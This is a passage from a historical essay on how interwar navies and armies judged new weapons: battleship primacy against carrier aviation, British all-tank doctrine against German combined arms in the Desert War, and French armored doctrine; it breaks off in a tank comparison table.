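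Eberle headed a special board on naval aviation, which reported in January 1925. The board described the battleship as "the element of ultimate force in the fleet", with every other type contributing to its work. It argued, mostly from geometry, that bombers would struggle to hit a moving ship from high altitude. A bomb dropped from 12,000 feet takes 28 seconds to fall, and in that time a ship at 21 knots travels almost 1,000 feet, about one and a half times the Washington's length. An aiming error of half a degree puts the bomb another 100 feet off. The British had dropped 114 bombs on their target ship Agamemnon from between 5,000 and 12,000 feet without hitting her. The board expected anti-aircraft guns to stop bombers that flew lower, because gunners had hit a cloth target towed at 4,500 feet in 75 percent of trials.

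The board was right about high-level bombing. Writing decades later, Johnson had heard of no American warship that Japanese high-level bombers had hit while it was under way. The board was far too confident about anti-aircraft guns, since a towed target sleeve doesn't swerve or shoot back as an aircraft can. Johnson concedes that prewar tests had shown how rarely guns could bring down high-flying aircraft, and that the guns became really effective only with better fire control and shells that exploded near their target.

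Even so, the recommendations were less conservative than the argument. According to HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, the board recommended building carriers up to the treaty limit, finishing the Lexington and the Saratoga quickly and starting a new 23,000-ton carrier. It also asked for enough modern aircraft and for aviation training for all qualified Naval Academy graduates after two years at sea. The board thought aircraft were unlikely to replace the battleship, but it hedged by recommending heavy spending on aviation in case they did.

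The historian William McBride is more critical of such officers. According to FitzSimonds's (2002) review of his book, *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945*, McBride argues that senior leaders generally resist technologies that threaten the capital ship, partly because they don't want to hand power to people with different skills. The board's language fits this thesis quite well, but its recommendations would have given those people more ships, more recruits and a definite policy for their assignments.

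Civilian writers could be more dogmatic than the admirals. In 1926 the naval journalist Hector Bywater dismissed the claim that aircraft and submarines would clear the seas of surface ships as "mere prophecy" with no evidence behind it, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *He that commands the sea .... commands the world itself*. He was right that they wouldn't, but he exaggerated in saying there was no evidence, five years after bombers sank the Ostfriesland. Supporters of the carrier also made confident claims. *Carrier Evolution IV* reports that Sims was calling the fast carrier "the capital ship of the future" in October 1925. He was eventually right, but he could not yet have proved it with any American carrier.

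### The British inquiry of 1936

By 1936 the question had become urgent in Britain, because the treaty ban on new battleships was about to end and each would cost roughly £8 million. The government set up a committee under Thomas Inskip, the minister who would later review the air force's plans. Its task, according to Hansard (1936), was to consider experiments on defense against aircraft and on the vulnerability of capital ships to air attack.

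The committee had the results of British trials going back to 1921, which had measured how far bombs of different sizes went through deck armor. In the extracts in Papers Past's *The Capital Ship*, it was fairly candid about what nobody knew. It accepted that a large air force in favorable conditions could destroy or cripple any battleship. The Admiralty and the Air Ministry agreed about the armor but not about anti-aircraft fire. The airmen thought that shells bursting nearby would hardly disturb a bomber's aim, while the sailors compared the effect to the roughest flying weather. The committee expected the fire to make the bombing somewhat less accurate, perhaps much less, and asked for more realistic trials, which it said should not be held back by lack of money. The Admiralty hoped for a battleship that bombs could not fatally damage, while critics believed that none could survive a concentrated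 attack. The committee guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

It still recommended building battleships, and its reasoning was close to the threshold formula. Britain would have wasted money if it built them and the believers in air power were right, but it would have "lost the Empire" if it stopped and they were wrong. To use invented numbers again, suppose stopping would save 1 in the first case and lose 50 in the second. Stopping would then make sense only if p exceeded 50/51, or about 98 percent, and nobody in 1936 had good reason to be that sure.

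This is a good argument for building some battleships, but a much weaker one for giving them priority, because the money for a battleship could buy carriers and aircraft instead, and a shortage of those could lose the Empire too. The Spectator's *Bomb and Battleship* (1936) came close to this objection. It suggested that, with so few facts, the only safe course was to build battleships and also as many aircraft as if there were no battleships, but that even spending on arms had to stop somewhere.

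The committee added that cruisers and smaller ships were more vulnerable than battleships, so anyone who gave up battleships because they were vulnerable ought to give up the rest of the surface fleet as well. This is true, but Inskip's committee had to judge how well battleships could survive, while the case for carriers depended on which ship could strike first. A ship that is easy to sink can still win if it can hurt the enemy from farther away. Sims had argued in 1921 that a fast carrier would keep out of a battleship's reach and attack it with torpedo planes.

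The committee also observed that the Americans had not stopped building capital ships, even though they had all the data from their own trials. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, since the London treaty had kept them from starting new ones. The trials did continue, as Inskip told Parliament in May 1938 (Hansard, 1938). On the whole, the committee's confidence fit the evidence better than its question did.

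### What aircraft could carry, and what they hit

Whether the battleship could keep its place depended on numbers that changed quickly. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) explains that around 1925 bombs could not reliably sink large warships, and naval aircraft could not have carried bombs that could. Torpedoes could sink them, but van Tol calls torpedo attacks almost suicidal.

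By about 1932 the US Navy had the Martin BM, a biplane that could dive steeply at a ship and release a 1,000-pound bomb. With a range of roughly 400 miles, it could attack perhaps 150 miles from its carrier and return. Diving largely avoided the geometric problem raised by the Eberle Board, because a bomb released in a dive at 2,000 feet falls for about five seconds, during which a ship at 21 knots moves less than 200 feet. Dive bombers scored much better than level bombers in peacetime, but nobody was shooting at the pilots, and a 1,000-pound bomb dropped from 2,000 feet might not penetrate the armored deck of a modern battleship.

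By about 1940, the new Douglas Dauntless could carry such a bomb to a target about 200 miles away, and Britain's slow Swordfish biplane could carry a torpedo of about 1,600 pounds. Hit rates against defended ships still varied a lot. In May 1941, nine Swordfish scored one hit on the German battleship Bismarck, and two days later fifteen scored two or perhaps three. These rates were not high, but a battleship could not take many such hits, and a carrier could send its aircraft again.

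Darkness and weather remained the battleship's best protection. Four pilots had made the first planned night landings on an American carrier in April 1925, but few carrier crews could attack at night even in 1941. Off southern Norway, the sun is up for only about six hours a day in December. A fleet armed only with aircraft would have been nearly helpless there for the rest of the day, and for longer in fog or heavy seas.

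### Norway, and what Congress bought in July 1940

The Norwegian campaign was the first of the war to test all this seriously at sea, and the evidence was mixed. In April 1940 British dive bombers sank the German cruiser Königsberg at her berth in Bergen. On 8 June the German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau used gunfire to sink the British carrier Glorious and both her escorting destroyers on their way home. A believer in battleships could reasonably cite this, but the Glorious had no aircraft in the air, and with scouts up she would probably have seen the Germans in time to turn away or attack.

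France surrendered two weeks later, and the US Congress paid for an enormous fleet. The balance between ship types gives some idea of what American planners believed before the big carrier attacks. The table starts with the treaty limits of 1922. The other figures come from U.S. Congress (1938), the *Naval Expansion Act, 14 June 1940* (1940), and the *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (1940), except for the ratios and the last row's totals, which are calculated.

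| | Capital ships (tons) | Carriers (tons) | Capital-ship tons per carrier ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit, 1922 | 525,000 | 135,000 | 3.9 |
| Act of May 1938 | 660,000 | 175,000 | 3.8 |
| Act of June 1940 | 660,000 | 254,500 | 2.6 |
| Act of July 1940 | 1,045,000 | 454,500 | 2.3 |

(The 1938 act has two figures for capital ships. The higher one, used here, applied if the president approved ships of more than 35,000 tons.)

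The ratio hardly moved for sixteen years, then fell by more than a third in two months. The July act alone added 385,000 tons of capital ships and 200,000 tons of carriers. It may have added about equal numbers of each. Countable lists seven battleships and 18 carriers, while America's Best History lists only seven carriers. Seven fits the tonnage better, because 18 carriers would average about 11,000 tons each, less than half the size of those the Navy was then ordering.

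So this was a much larger hedge than the one in 1925. The act also let the Navy vary the tonnage of each type, which made it easier to change plans later. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, was already calling the carrier and its escorts "the spearhead of all modern naval task forces". Yet the ships on order still reflected older priorities. Time's *Navy* lists ten battleships due between 1941 and 1944, but only five carriers due between 1942 and 1945.

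### How the war removed the excuses of 1921

On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 Swordfish from the carrier Illustrious attacked the Italian fleet in harbor at Taranto. Eleven carried torpedoes, five of which hit, and three battleships were out of action by morning. The ships were at anchor, as the Ostfriesland had been, but most of the other conditions the board had listed in 1921 no longer applied. The Italian ships had crews and anti-aircraft guns, it was dark, and the aircraft had flown from a carrier about 170 miles away without destroyers to mark the route.

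The Bismarck was a moving target in the open Atlantic. She sank the British battlecruiser Hood on 24 May 1941 and was heading for safety in France when fifteen Swordfish from the carrier Ark Royal attacked her in a gale. One torpedo jammed her rudder. The British battleships King George V and Rodney caught up with her the next morning and destroyed her guns. Aircraft had made the victory possible but had not won it alone, so supporters of carriers and supporters of battleships could both still cite it as evidence.

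A December 1941 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute shows how a thoughtful professional read these events. He considered aircraft incomparably better than cruisers for scouting and wanted more carriers in place of the large cruisers the Navy planned. He also noted that German aircraft had attacked British ships off Crete for 14 hours and sunk two cruisers and four destroyers. However, he thought better guns would soon stop dive bombers, and he proposed slower battleships with thicker armor because the Rodney had won by closing to 10,000 yards and firing. He had changed his mind a good deal but still kept the battleship at the center of the fleet. A battleship built for his preferred 21 knots could not have kept up with the fast carriers.

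On 10 December 1941, land-based Japanese naval aircraft attacked the British battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse off Malaya. Both ships were under way, with trained crews and working guns, but the aircraft sank them within about two hours without help from any warship. The Japanese lost three aircraft.

Of the conditions listed in 1921, the only important one left was that the ships had no fighters to protect them. Johnson had argued in 1921 that light fighters would keep bombers away from a fleet, and he was largely right. But out at sea the fighters have to come from a carrier, and a battleship that can't safely go anywhere without a carrier has lost its primacy, because it is no longer the ship that the others exist to help.

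Battleships were still useful, mostly at night. One night in November 1942, off Guadalcanal in the Solomon Islands, a new American battleship, also called Washington, used radar to find the Japanese battleship Kirishima and wrecked her with gunfire. Two nights earlier, American cruisers and destroyers had crippled another Japanese battleship, Hiei, at close range. Hiei could not get away before daylight, and aircraft attacked her until she sank.

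### When primacy stopped being reasonable

The battleship should have lost its primacy in the building program before it did in battle plans. An admiral planning a battle needed to know what aircraft could do that year, but someone ordering a battleship had to guess what aircraft would be able to do when it was finished, about four years later, and for perhaps twenty years after that.

In 1925 it was reasonable to rely on the battleship. Admiral Sims made the best case against it, but his case depended on inventions that did not exist yet. The best case for it was that no carrier aircraft could carry a bomb that would sink a battleship. It was right to wait before replacing the battleship, and building the carriers that the Washington Naval Treaty permitted was a sensible hedge.

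Between about 1932 and 1936, dive bombers made the case against the battleship's primacy much stronger. But the treaty ban on new battleships was still in force, so navies didn't have to choose yet and could experiment while losing little by waiting.

The years from 1937 to mid-1940 are the hardest to judge. A navy that stopped building battleships while its rivals continued would have had little to stop enemy battleships with at night or in bad weather, and the loss of the carrier Glorious suggested that this danger was real. But the range and payload of aircraft had been growing for fifteen years, and new battleships would have to face later, more capable planes. It was reasonable to keep building some battleships throughout this period. Giving them priority for funding was already doubtful by 1938 and hard to defend by the summer of 1940, roughly when Congress began to move away from it.

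The evidence justified changing battle plans at some point between Taranto in November 1940 and the sinking of the Bismarck in May 1941. Swordfish had already badly damaged two French battleships, the Dunkerque and the Richelieu, in July 1940, but both were in harbor and British guns had hit the Dunkerque first, so a cautious admiral could still treat them as special cases. By the following May, carrier aircraft had also put three Italian battleships out of action in one night and crippled the Bismarck at sea. The British still needed guns to finish the Bismarck, but their battleships caught her only because a torpedo from one of the aircraft had jammed her rudder.

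By this reckoning the US Navy was slow rather than reckless, and its hedge gave it large carriers under construction when it needed them. The clearest candidate for costly conservatism is the British decision to send the Prince of Wales and the Repulse up the coast of Malaya without fighter cover, a year after the air attack on warships at Taranto and half a year after those off Crete. Japanese aircraft sank both ships, and about 840 men died. There were reasons for the decision, since Japanese troops were landing to the north and no aircraft had previously sunk a battleship at sea. But the Admiralty had seen its own biplanes cripple the Bismarck that May.

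## Combined arms against all-tank forces: Germany and Britain

The British army may well have been harmed by too much enthusiasm for innovation, rather than by too much conservatism. In 1927 it formed what Kuo calls the world's first fully mechanized combat brigade, but in 1941 and 1942 it lost several battles in North Africa to German forces that usually had fewer tanks.

The German and British armies both expected a lot from tanks but disagreed about what should go with them. The Germans settled on combined arms, in which artillery shells the enemy's anti-tank guns, infantry deal with the surviving gunners, engineers clear the mines, and tanks drive through the gap. British enthusiasts wanted a force made up almost entirely of tanks. It would go around the enemy's defenses, defeat the enemy's tanks, and then attack the headquarters and supplies in the rear.

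Combined arms and all-tank forces both looked sensible in the 1920s. Combined arms had worked in 1918, when British infantry and tanks advanced behind a moving curtain of shells while other guns silenced the German artillery. But these attacks were slow and required a great many men and shells. All-tank forces were meant to avoid both problems. Tanks lost their speed advantage if they had to wait for men on foot, and the trucks of the time often could not follow them across country. If tanks could drive around a defended line, the army would not need the men and shells to break through it.

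### What Fuller and Liddell Hart promised

The main spokesmen for all-tank forces were Colonel J. F. C. Fuller, a wartime staff officer in the Tank Corps, and Captain Basil Liddell Hart, who became a military journalist. Fuller predicted that the next war would open with a fight for "tank supremacy" while the infantry, artillery and cavalry looked on. In 1924 Liddell Hart wrote that the tank would "swallow" the infantryman, the field gunner, the engineer and the signaller. The older arms would mostly occupy the ground that tanks had won.

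They also thought tanks would be useful for nearly everything else the army did. Tanks could reach distant colonial revolts quickly, and Fuller even suggested using them to spray rioters with non-lethal gas. He claimed that one division of the new type would be worth at least four existing ones in a major war and almost any number in a small one, though no trials supported these figures.

The promise appealed to an army short of men and money. Britain had 3.5 million soldiers at the end of the war and about 350,000 two years later. In 1920 the head of the army, Henry Wilson, described his troops as "strong nowhere, weak everywhere". Meanwhile the empire had grown from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter, and in 1925 Britain agreed in the Locarno Treaty to uphold Germany's borders with France and Belgium. Yet under the Ten Year Rule the army could not justify a force for Europe, and its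 budget fell by another quarter between 1922–23 and 1925–26. Any money for tanks had to come from cuts elsewhere in the army.

### The exercises of 1927 and 1928

George Milne, a later successor to Wilson, agreed in February 1926 to set up an Experimental Mechanized Force. Colonel George Lindsay, the inspector of the Royal Tank Corps, persuaded him to center it on tanks instead of building a complete mechanized division, partly to save men and money. Milne offered the command to Fuller, who turned it down.

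Even so, the force included more than tanks. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Experiments* (1927), a short report of the War Office announcement, lists a tank battalion, an armored car company, artillery, engineers, signallers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns. All the units had motor transport, but much of it was unarmored.

The first maneuvers on Salisbury Plain, in August 1927, impressed spectators. *Terrors of Modern War*, a press-agency report, describes 200 tanks "carrying all before them", although that seems far too many for a force with one tank battalion. According to *Mechanised Warfare*, another newspaper report, Major-General Ernest Swinton, one of the tank's inventors, concluded that tanks would do the real fighting on flat, open ground. He thought infantry and cavalry would be useless there until one side had lost its machines.

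The mechanized force did less well in the big exercises that ended each season. In 1927 it had to capture some high ground from an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry, but the infantry marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same infantry division, reinforced with some tanks, armored cars and extra artillery, fought the mechanized force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate. Many of the medium tanks broke down even on short trips. The army could do little about this, because one experimental medium tank could cost more than a year's budget for tank experiments.

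Major General John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the maneuvers, admitted that he had designed the 1928 exercises to expose the force's limitations rather than show off its powers. This was a good way to learn about a new weapon, but it also gave the enthusiasts an excuse to discount the results. Liddell Hart thought the 1927 season had shown how freely a mechanized force could strike. He wrote that the 1928 season had taught only what reasoning, "the cheapest form of experiment", had already made obvious. He thought the trouble was that armored and unarmored vehicles did not mix, and that the answer was an all-tank force.

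The mixed force's failure could mean either that the tanks had too little support or that the other vehicles had slowed them down. But the force's own commander warned that such formations were vulnerable to anti-tank guns and artillery, and a general staff memorandum criticized attacks on defended positions without enough covering fire.

Liddell Hart replied that the umpires had overrated the anti-tank guns. Colored flags represented these guns in the exercises, and he argued that flags were cheap, whereas no real division could afford enough guns to protect itself on all sides. Flags were indeed cheaper than guns, but light guns that could pierce a British tank already existed and cost far less than a tank. His argument therefore depended on a future enemy buying too few of these guns.

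In November 1928 the war minister told Parliament that the force would disperse. He said that it had "fulfilled its purpose" and that the army would form two new mechanized groups to extend the experiment (Hansard, 1928). The dispersal therefore does not by itself prove that the generals suppressed the tank.

### The road to the armored division of 1939

Milne had already made up his mind by September 1927, when he told the force that it was working "on absolutely the right lines" and described it swinging around an enemy's flank, normally without infantry. He then had Colonel Charles Broad, a supporter of all-tank forces, write the army's manuals on armored warfare, which appeared in 1929 and 1931. In them, light tanks would scout and medium tanks would strike. In the second manual, Broad considered artillery support for attacks on prepared positions but assumed that such attacks would be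 rare.

The next head of the army, Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, made an all-tank brigade permanent in 1933. Its commander, Percy Hobart, wanted it to operate alone, deep in the enemy's rear. Lindsay had come to prefer a division that combined tanks with infantry and artillery, and the two men tried this out in a 1934 exercise. Lindsay had three days to get Hobart's brigade, an infantry brigade and motorized artillery through an ordinary infantry division and destroy its supplies and command posts. The defenders sent motorized units behind him, blocked his retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and won.

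The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership, and his idea of a mixed division lost support to Hobart's. This was an odd conclusion to draw from a defeat by mines and guns, which are the obstacles tanks most need engineers and artillery to overcome. Over the next five years, the army steadily reduced the supporting arms in its design for an armored division. The final prewar version had a single infantry battalion, whereas British armored divisions later in the war had four.

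### Germany's slower route

In December 1919 Hans von Seeckt, who would lead the German army from 1920 to 1926, assigned several hundred officers to more than fifty committees to study the lost war. He asked them, among other things, which problems the war had left unsolved. The manual that followed in 1921, *Leadership and Battle with Combined Arms*, covered tanks, although Germany could not legally own any.

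The army also considered two radical ideas and dropped both. Seeckt wanted a small professional force that would strike before an enemy could mobilize. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, the army could do nothing, and many officers decided his plan was unrealistic. Others proposed a guerrilla war against an invader, but this failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. German officers were more willing than British officers to count a bad result against an idea, though their ideas were not always better.

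From 1929 to 1933 the German army ran a secret tank school with the Soviets at Kazan, on the Volga. Some future instructors drove real tanks there, and engineers tested prototypes. The school was small, and the army still worked out most of its doctrine with plywood dummy tanks. By 1932 it had decided to use tanks within a mechanized force of all arms. It formed its first three panzer (armored) divisions in October 1935 and had ten by May 1940.

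Each panzer division had its own motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns, and the troops trained together. If enemy tanks appeared, German tank crews were supposed to fall back and draw them onto hidden anti-tank guns, a method that came from First World War defensive tactics. The early panzer divisions still had too many tanks for their infantry, though the imbalance was smaller than in Britain.

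### Whether "blitzkrieg" was a doctrine

Most of the German army of 1940 traveled on foot, although many people assume it was a fully mechanized force with a new doctrine called blitzkrieg, or "lightning war". Only about one German division in ten moved entirely by motor vehicle. An ordinary infantry division relied on several thousand horses to pull its guns and wagons, and used railroads for longer distances.

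The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that Germany beat France quickly without a prewar plan for lightning wars, and that people turned the campaign into a doctrine afterward. Germany had been arming for a long war. The plan to send most of the armor through the Ardennes forest was a gamble that many senior officers disliked, and commanders such as Heinz Guderian then drove west faster than their superiors wanted. The high command was so nervous about its success that it halted the tanks outside Dunkirk.

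This is convincing about strategy, but it may understate how much the German army had prepared below that level. Its officers had practiced close cooperation between arms, deep attacks on a narrow front, and leaving decisions to the commander on the spot. They applied these older habits with engines and radios. The victory of 1940 is therefore poor evidence for the ideas of Fuller and Liddell Hart, which the British army had come closer to trying than the German army had.

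### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

It still needs explaining why a professional army would adopt a doctrine that its own exercises had called into question. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that innovation is most likely to weaken a force when the state's commitments exceed its resources, because the force then gives up existing capabilities without clear evidence that the new ones work. His 2021 draft sets out the steps:

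1. A service's commitments grow while its money or manpower shrinks.
2. Political leaders will neither give up commitments nor pay for a larger force, so a cheaper way of fighting looks attractive.
3. Officers begin to fear that their service cannot do its job. They listen to radical proposals, read thin evidence generously, and adopt the new idea before they have properly tested the objections.
4. The service runs down its older capabilities to pay for the new one.
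5. In war, the new capability disappoints, the old ones are too weak to help, and units go back to earlier methods.

Kuo expects less pressure and more gradual change when commitments grow without a cut in resources, or when resources shrink without new commitments. He counts Germany among these cases. His theory does not predict that such innovations will succeed, so he uses Germany as an illustration and Britain as the real test of the theory.

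The British evidence fits the first two steps well. It also shows radical proposals and, after 1934 at least, wishful thinking. "Rushed" is harder to accept because twelve years passed between the first experiment and the war, although Kuo is right that the manuals came before any serious study of anti-tank guns. The fourth step has an obvious alternative explanation. The British army had lost nine-tenths of its men and spent twenty years policing an empire, so it might have forgotten how to run a big artillery attack even if it had never adopted tanks.

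Whether Germany had the easier problem is also debatable. A country with 100,000 soldiers and hostile neighbors on both sides was surely overstretched. Kuo answers that German officers did not feel a professional crisis, because their government shared their aim of overturning the treaty and they expected to rearm. This may be true, but the theory then depends on what officers felt, which is easier to misjudge than a budget.

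In his doctoral dissertation, *Military Magic*, Kuo also looks for the pattern in the US Navy's and Air Force's preparations for strategic bombing before the Korean War, and in the US Army's reorganizations of its divisions between 1952 and 1965. According to George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025), he was still completing a book on the subject in October 2025.

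### The test in the desert

Kuo tests the British doctrine on the Desert War in Libya and Egypt from February 1941, when German armor began to arrive, to November 1942, when American landings in northwest Africa complicated the analysis. Conditions should have favored the British, because the country was open, Hobart himself had trained their armored division there, and they began almost every battle with more tanks, infantry and artillery than the enemy. Kuo leaves out France in 1940, where British armor arrived late and badly equipped.

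He also leaves out the British victory over the Italians in the winter of 1940–41, because he says the Italians had poor tanks and low morale and the 7th Armored Division fought only minor skirmishes. The claim about skirmishes is doubtful, since troops from that division cut off the retreating Italians at Beda Fomm in February 1941 and forced them to surrender. However, the battle is weak evidence for all-tank forces, because infantry and artillery blocked the road while tanks attacked from the flank.

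| Battle | Dates | Result for the British |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Brevity | 15–16 May 1941 | Failed to reach the besieged port of Tobruk |
| Operation Battleaxe | 15–17 June 1941 | Failed again, with heavy tank losses |
| Operation Crusader | 18 November–30 December 1941 | Relieved Tobruk, with heavy tank losses |
| Gazala | 26 May–21 June 1942 | Lost Tobruk and retreated into Egypt |
| First Alamein | 1–27 July 1942 | Stopped the Axis advance, but counterattacks failed |
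| Alam Halfa | 30 August–5 September 1942 | Stopped a second Axis attack |
| Second Alamein | 23 October–4 November 1942 | Broke the Axis line |

In the early battles British tanks went looking for German tanks to destroy. The German commander, Erwin Rommel, lured them onto his anti-tank guns and kept his own tanks for easier targets, such as supply columns and infantry. British artillery could have shelled the anti-tank guns, but the armored divisions usually left their artillery behind. In Operation Crusader the British had far more field guns overall, but the panzer divisions typically had more artillery support where the tanks fought.

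The infantry suffered as well, because its commanders had come to rely on tanks for protection. During First Alamein, British infantry brigades captured positions at night, but their supporting arms got lost or never set off. German tanks destroyed several of these brigades at dawn.

British defensive fighting improved first. At Alam Halfa, tanks and anti-tank guns hid in the folds of a ridge and held their fire until the Germans were within 300 yards, and then more than 100 field guns joined in. Bernard Montgomery, the new commander, spent most of the next two months retraining infantry, tanks and artillery to attack together. At Second Alamein, his artillery destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns at the start, and the infantry advanced behind a moving barrage much as it had in 1918. He had predicted that the battle would last 10 to 12 days with about 13,000 casualties, and it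 lasted 12 days with 13,110.

Rommel's skill is the most popular alternative explanation for the British defeats. Kuo objects that Rommel was in command for most of the period, including battles he lost, so his presence cannot explain the change. But his situation did change: when the British attacked in October 1942, he was short of fuel, far from his ports, and on sick leave.

Equipment is a more serious rival explanation. The Germans had better anti-tank guns for much of the period, and historians disagree about whether British tanks were as good as theirs. The British received better anti-tank guns during 1942, and Montgomery had new American Sherman tanks at Second Alamein. But the British had lost at Gazala with American Grant tanks that were a match for most German ones, and First Alamein was fought before Montgomery or the Shermans arrived. Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the New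 Zealand Division, blamed the earlier failures on a lack of artillery support for the tanks rather than on the tanks themselves.

Training is hard to separate from doctrine. British troops had trained for the wrong kind of battle, and Montgomery corrected the doctrine by retraining them. Officers on both sides noticed the difference. Rommel remarked that the British armored divisions, unlike his own, consisted entirely of armor. Kuo's explanation seems strong for the defeats up to June 1942, but it is weaker for the scale of the victory in November, when Montgomery also had roughly twice as many men and tanks as his opponent.

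### What remains of the story about reactionary generals

The British army's leaders largely favored mechanization, according to Robert Larson, Harold Winton, J. P. Harris and others who studied the records. Milne and Montgomery-Massingberd both backed the tank brigade. In 1937 a senior staff officer wrote that most of the army regarded the armored brigade as a commander's "most powerful offensive agent". Even most cavalry officers wanted mechanization to work once the army had decided on it, if only to save their regiments. Until the 1980s, most accounts of British armor had followed Liddell Hart, who blamed conservative generals for suppressing a few far-sighted tank officers. He was not a neutral historian, since he had been one of the main advocates of armor himself.

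The older view is right that progress was slow. Five years passed between the dispersal of the experimental force and the permanent tank brigade, and the army entered the war without a good medium tank. Lack of money explains much of this delay, but perhaps not all of it. Murray and Kier both describe a gentlemanly officer corps that undervalued professional study, and the habits of separate regiments may have made it harder for tanks, infantry and guns to work together. Kuo replies that the War Office had broken down many of the barriers between regiments before 1914. But in 1942 the British commander in the Middle East, Claude Auchinleck, was still complaining that the armored corps behaved like "an army within an army".

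Liddell Hart's story is wrong in claiming that the army would have done better if it had listened to the enthusiasts. It did listen to them, and it lost hundreds of tanks because they disregarded anti-tank guns. The experiments of 1927 and 1928 were well worth running, and nobody could yet be sure which mix of arms would work. The enthusiasm became harmful later, when the army wrote the all-tank idea into its manuals and then, after the defeat of 1934, removed still more infantry and artillery from its armored forces. Burnett-Stuart, who had deliberately made the exercises hard for the tanks, had given the army a much better warning than the enthusiasts did.

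## Armored doctrine fixed from above: France, the Soviet Union and the United States

British tank officers had a large say in how their army used tanks, with both good and bad results. Tank officers in France, the Soviet Union and the United States had much less say, because the French high command, Stalin's circle and Congress decided for them.

Lock-in here means that a decision made outside the tank branch fixes what tanks may be used for. Officers can still improve tanks within the permitted role, but evidence for a different role rarely reaches anyone able and willing to act on it.

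Lock-in can look like a dislike of novelty, but the two should differ in three observable ways. A locked-in army may buy thousands of excellent tanks and use them all in the approved way, while generals who dislike new machines buy few of them. Lock-in should also be weaker in any branch that the decision doesn't cover, whereas dislike should appear throughout the army. Finally, lock-in lasts until somebody changes the law, the ruling or the people in charge, even after a good trial that might persuade a skeptic. Lock-in isn't always a mistake, because if the high command guesses right, the whole army starts training early for the right battle.

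### Methodical battle and the French conscript

French officers called their way of fighting *bataille conduite*, usually translated as methodical battle. Small Wars Journal and Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describe a tightly controlled battle that went roughly like this:

1. The army holds a prepared position and weakens the attacker with defensive fire.
2. Commanders gather a large superiority before they attack. The usual assumption was three times the enemy's infantry, six times his artillery and fifteen times his ammunition.
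3. Massed artillery shells the first stretch of enemy ground.
4. Infantry and supporting tanks advance a short distance, on a strict timetable, to a phase line, where they stop.
5. The guns prepare the next stretch, and the cycle repeats.

The method came from attacks that had worked in 1918. It saved lives, which mattered to a country with far fewer young men than Germany, and inexperienced troops could follow it. But it was slow, and it relied on the enemy giving the French time to prepare each step.

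Most French soldiers were inexperienced. France cut compulsory service from three years to two in 1921, to 18 months in 1923 and to one year in 1928, and returned to two years only in 1935 (Doughty, *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, 1974). Professional soldiers mostly guarded the frontier, trained conscripts and staffed headquarters. In a war, reservists would fill most of the army. This suited the republican tradition of the nation in arms, in which the whole people defended the country. Many on the left feared that a professional army would start wars or turn against the republic.

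Kier traces the defensive doctrine to officers' beliefs about conscripts rather than to the conscription law. General Narcisse Chauvineau, for example, thought attacking at the start of a war would require a special army of men who served at least four years.

One difficulty for Kier is that doctrine hardly changed when the term of service doubled in 1935, although her supporters could answer that many of the reservists had still served only one year. A second difficulty is that officers had reasons to prefer defense whatever they thought of conscripts, such as the firepower of modern weapons. *Au contact* (Passmore 2025) also makes French military culture look less uniform. It shows that officers and politicians argued constantly about infantry tactics, and that French troops changed theirs substantially while patrolling in front of the Maginot Line in 1939–40.

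### How the French infantry kept the tanks

After the First World War, the French High Command abolished the separate tank headquarters and put tanks under the infantry. General Estienne, the founder of the French tank force, called for a simple armored division in 1922, and General Doumenc asked for large armored units in 1927, but neither got what he asked for.

In September 1932 the French army tested a heavy armored formation. According to Weapons and Warfare, it had only three B1 heavy tanks, and the rest were light infantry tanks that could not really work with them. The account identifies the light tanks as the R35 and H35, which did not exist yet, so its details may be unreliable. The army considered the trial a failure and concentrated on light tanks for the infantry. Liddell Hart had drawn the opposite lesson from Britain's mixed force of 1928, but both trials were too flawed to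 support either conclusion.

In 1934 Lieutenant Colonel Charles de Gaulle proposed an armored force of six divisions, each with a brigade of tanks, one of infantry and one of artillery. On paper these divisions were better balanced than the armored division with which Britain entered the war. But he wanted 100,000 professional volunteers to man the force, and he wrote about striking beyond the frontier. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, recalled being tempted by massed armor but firmly opposed to a professional army. General Maurin, a war minister, asked why France would venture beyond a fortified barrier that had cost billions.

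Doughty finds that every war minister from 1932 to May 1940 attacked the plan, as did the four generals who led the army between the early 1920s and 1940. The argument about professional soldiers displaced any proper study of large tank units, and Doughty blames both de Gaulle and his opponents for this. That seems slightly harsh, since the infantry had controlled the tanks for over a decade by then, but the proposal probably did make it harder to free them from infantry control. In 1935 the High Command announced that it alone was qualified to define doctrine, and military writers afterward did little more than repeat the official view.

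French officers knew that tanks could be used differently. At a conference in Verdun in August 1939, according to Weapons and Warfare, speakers predicted that the Germans would mass whole armored divisions on favorable ground, attack by surprise and push through as far as they could. Yet the French manual for tank divisions that year still prescribed successive objectives, tight control and the task of helping an infantry corps forward, according to another Weapons and Warfare article. Even after Germany had beaten Poland, the operations bureau concluded that French tactics needed no change. That conclusion is the clearest sign of bad calibration in the French case, because the bureau by then had evidence from a real campaign.

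The cavalry had more freedom because the infantry did not control its vehicles. It formed light mechanized divisions, and Weapons and Warfare calls its 1939 regulation the French army's most forward-thinking regulation on armor between the wars. General Maxime Weygand, one of the four generals who rejected de Gaulle's plan, had himself arranged to convert a cavalry division and to give five infantry divisions motor transport, which suggests that he did not reject the plan out of a dislike of machines.

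### French and German tanks in May 1940

When Germany attacked in May 1940, the French and German armies had almost the same number of tanks on the western front. Doughty counts 2,431 French tanks and 2,439 German ones, excluding German command vehicles. About three in five of the German tanks were Panzer Is and Panzer IIs, which were little use against other tanks. The table gives approximate figures for the main types.

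| Tank | Thickest armor (mm) | Main armament |
|---|---|---|
| French B1 bis (heavy) | 60 | 75 mm gun in the hull, 47 mm in the turret |
| French Somua S35 (cavalry) | 45 | 47 mm gun |
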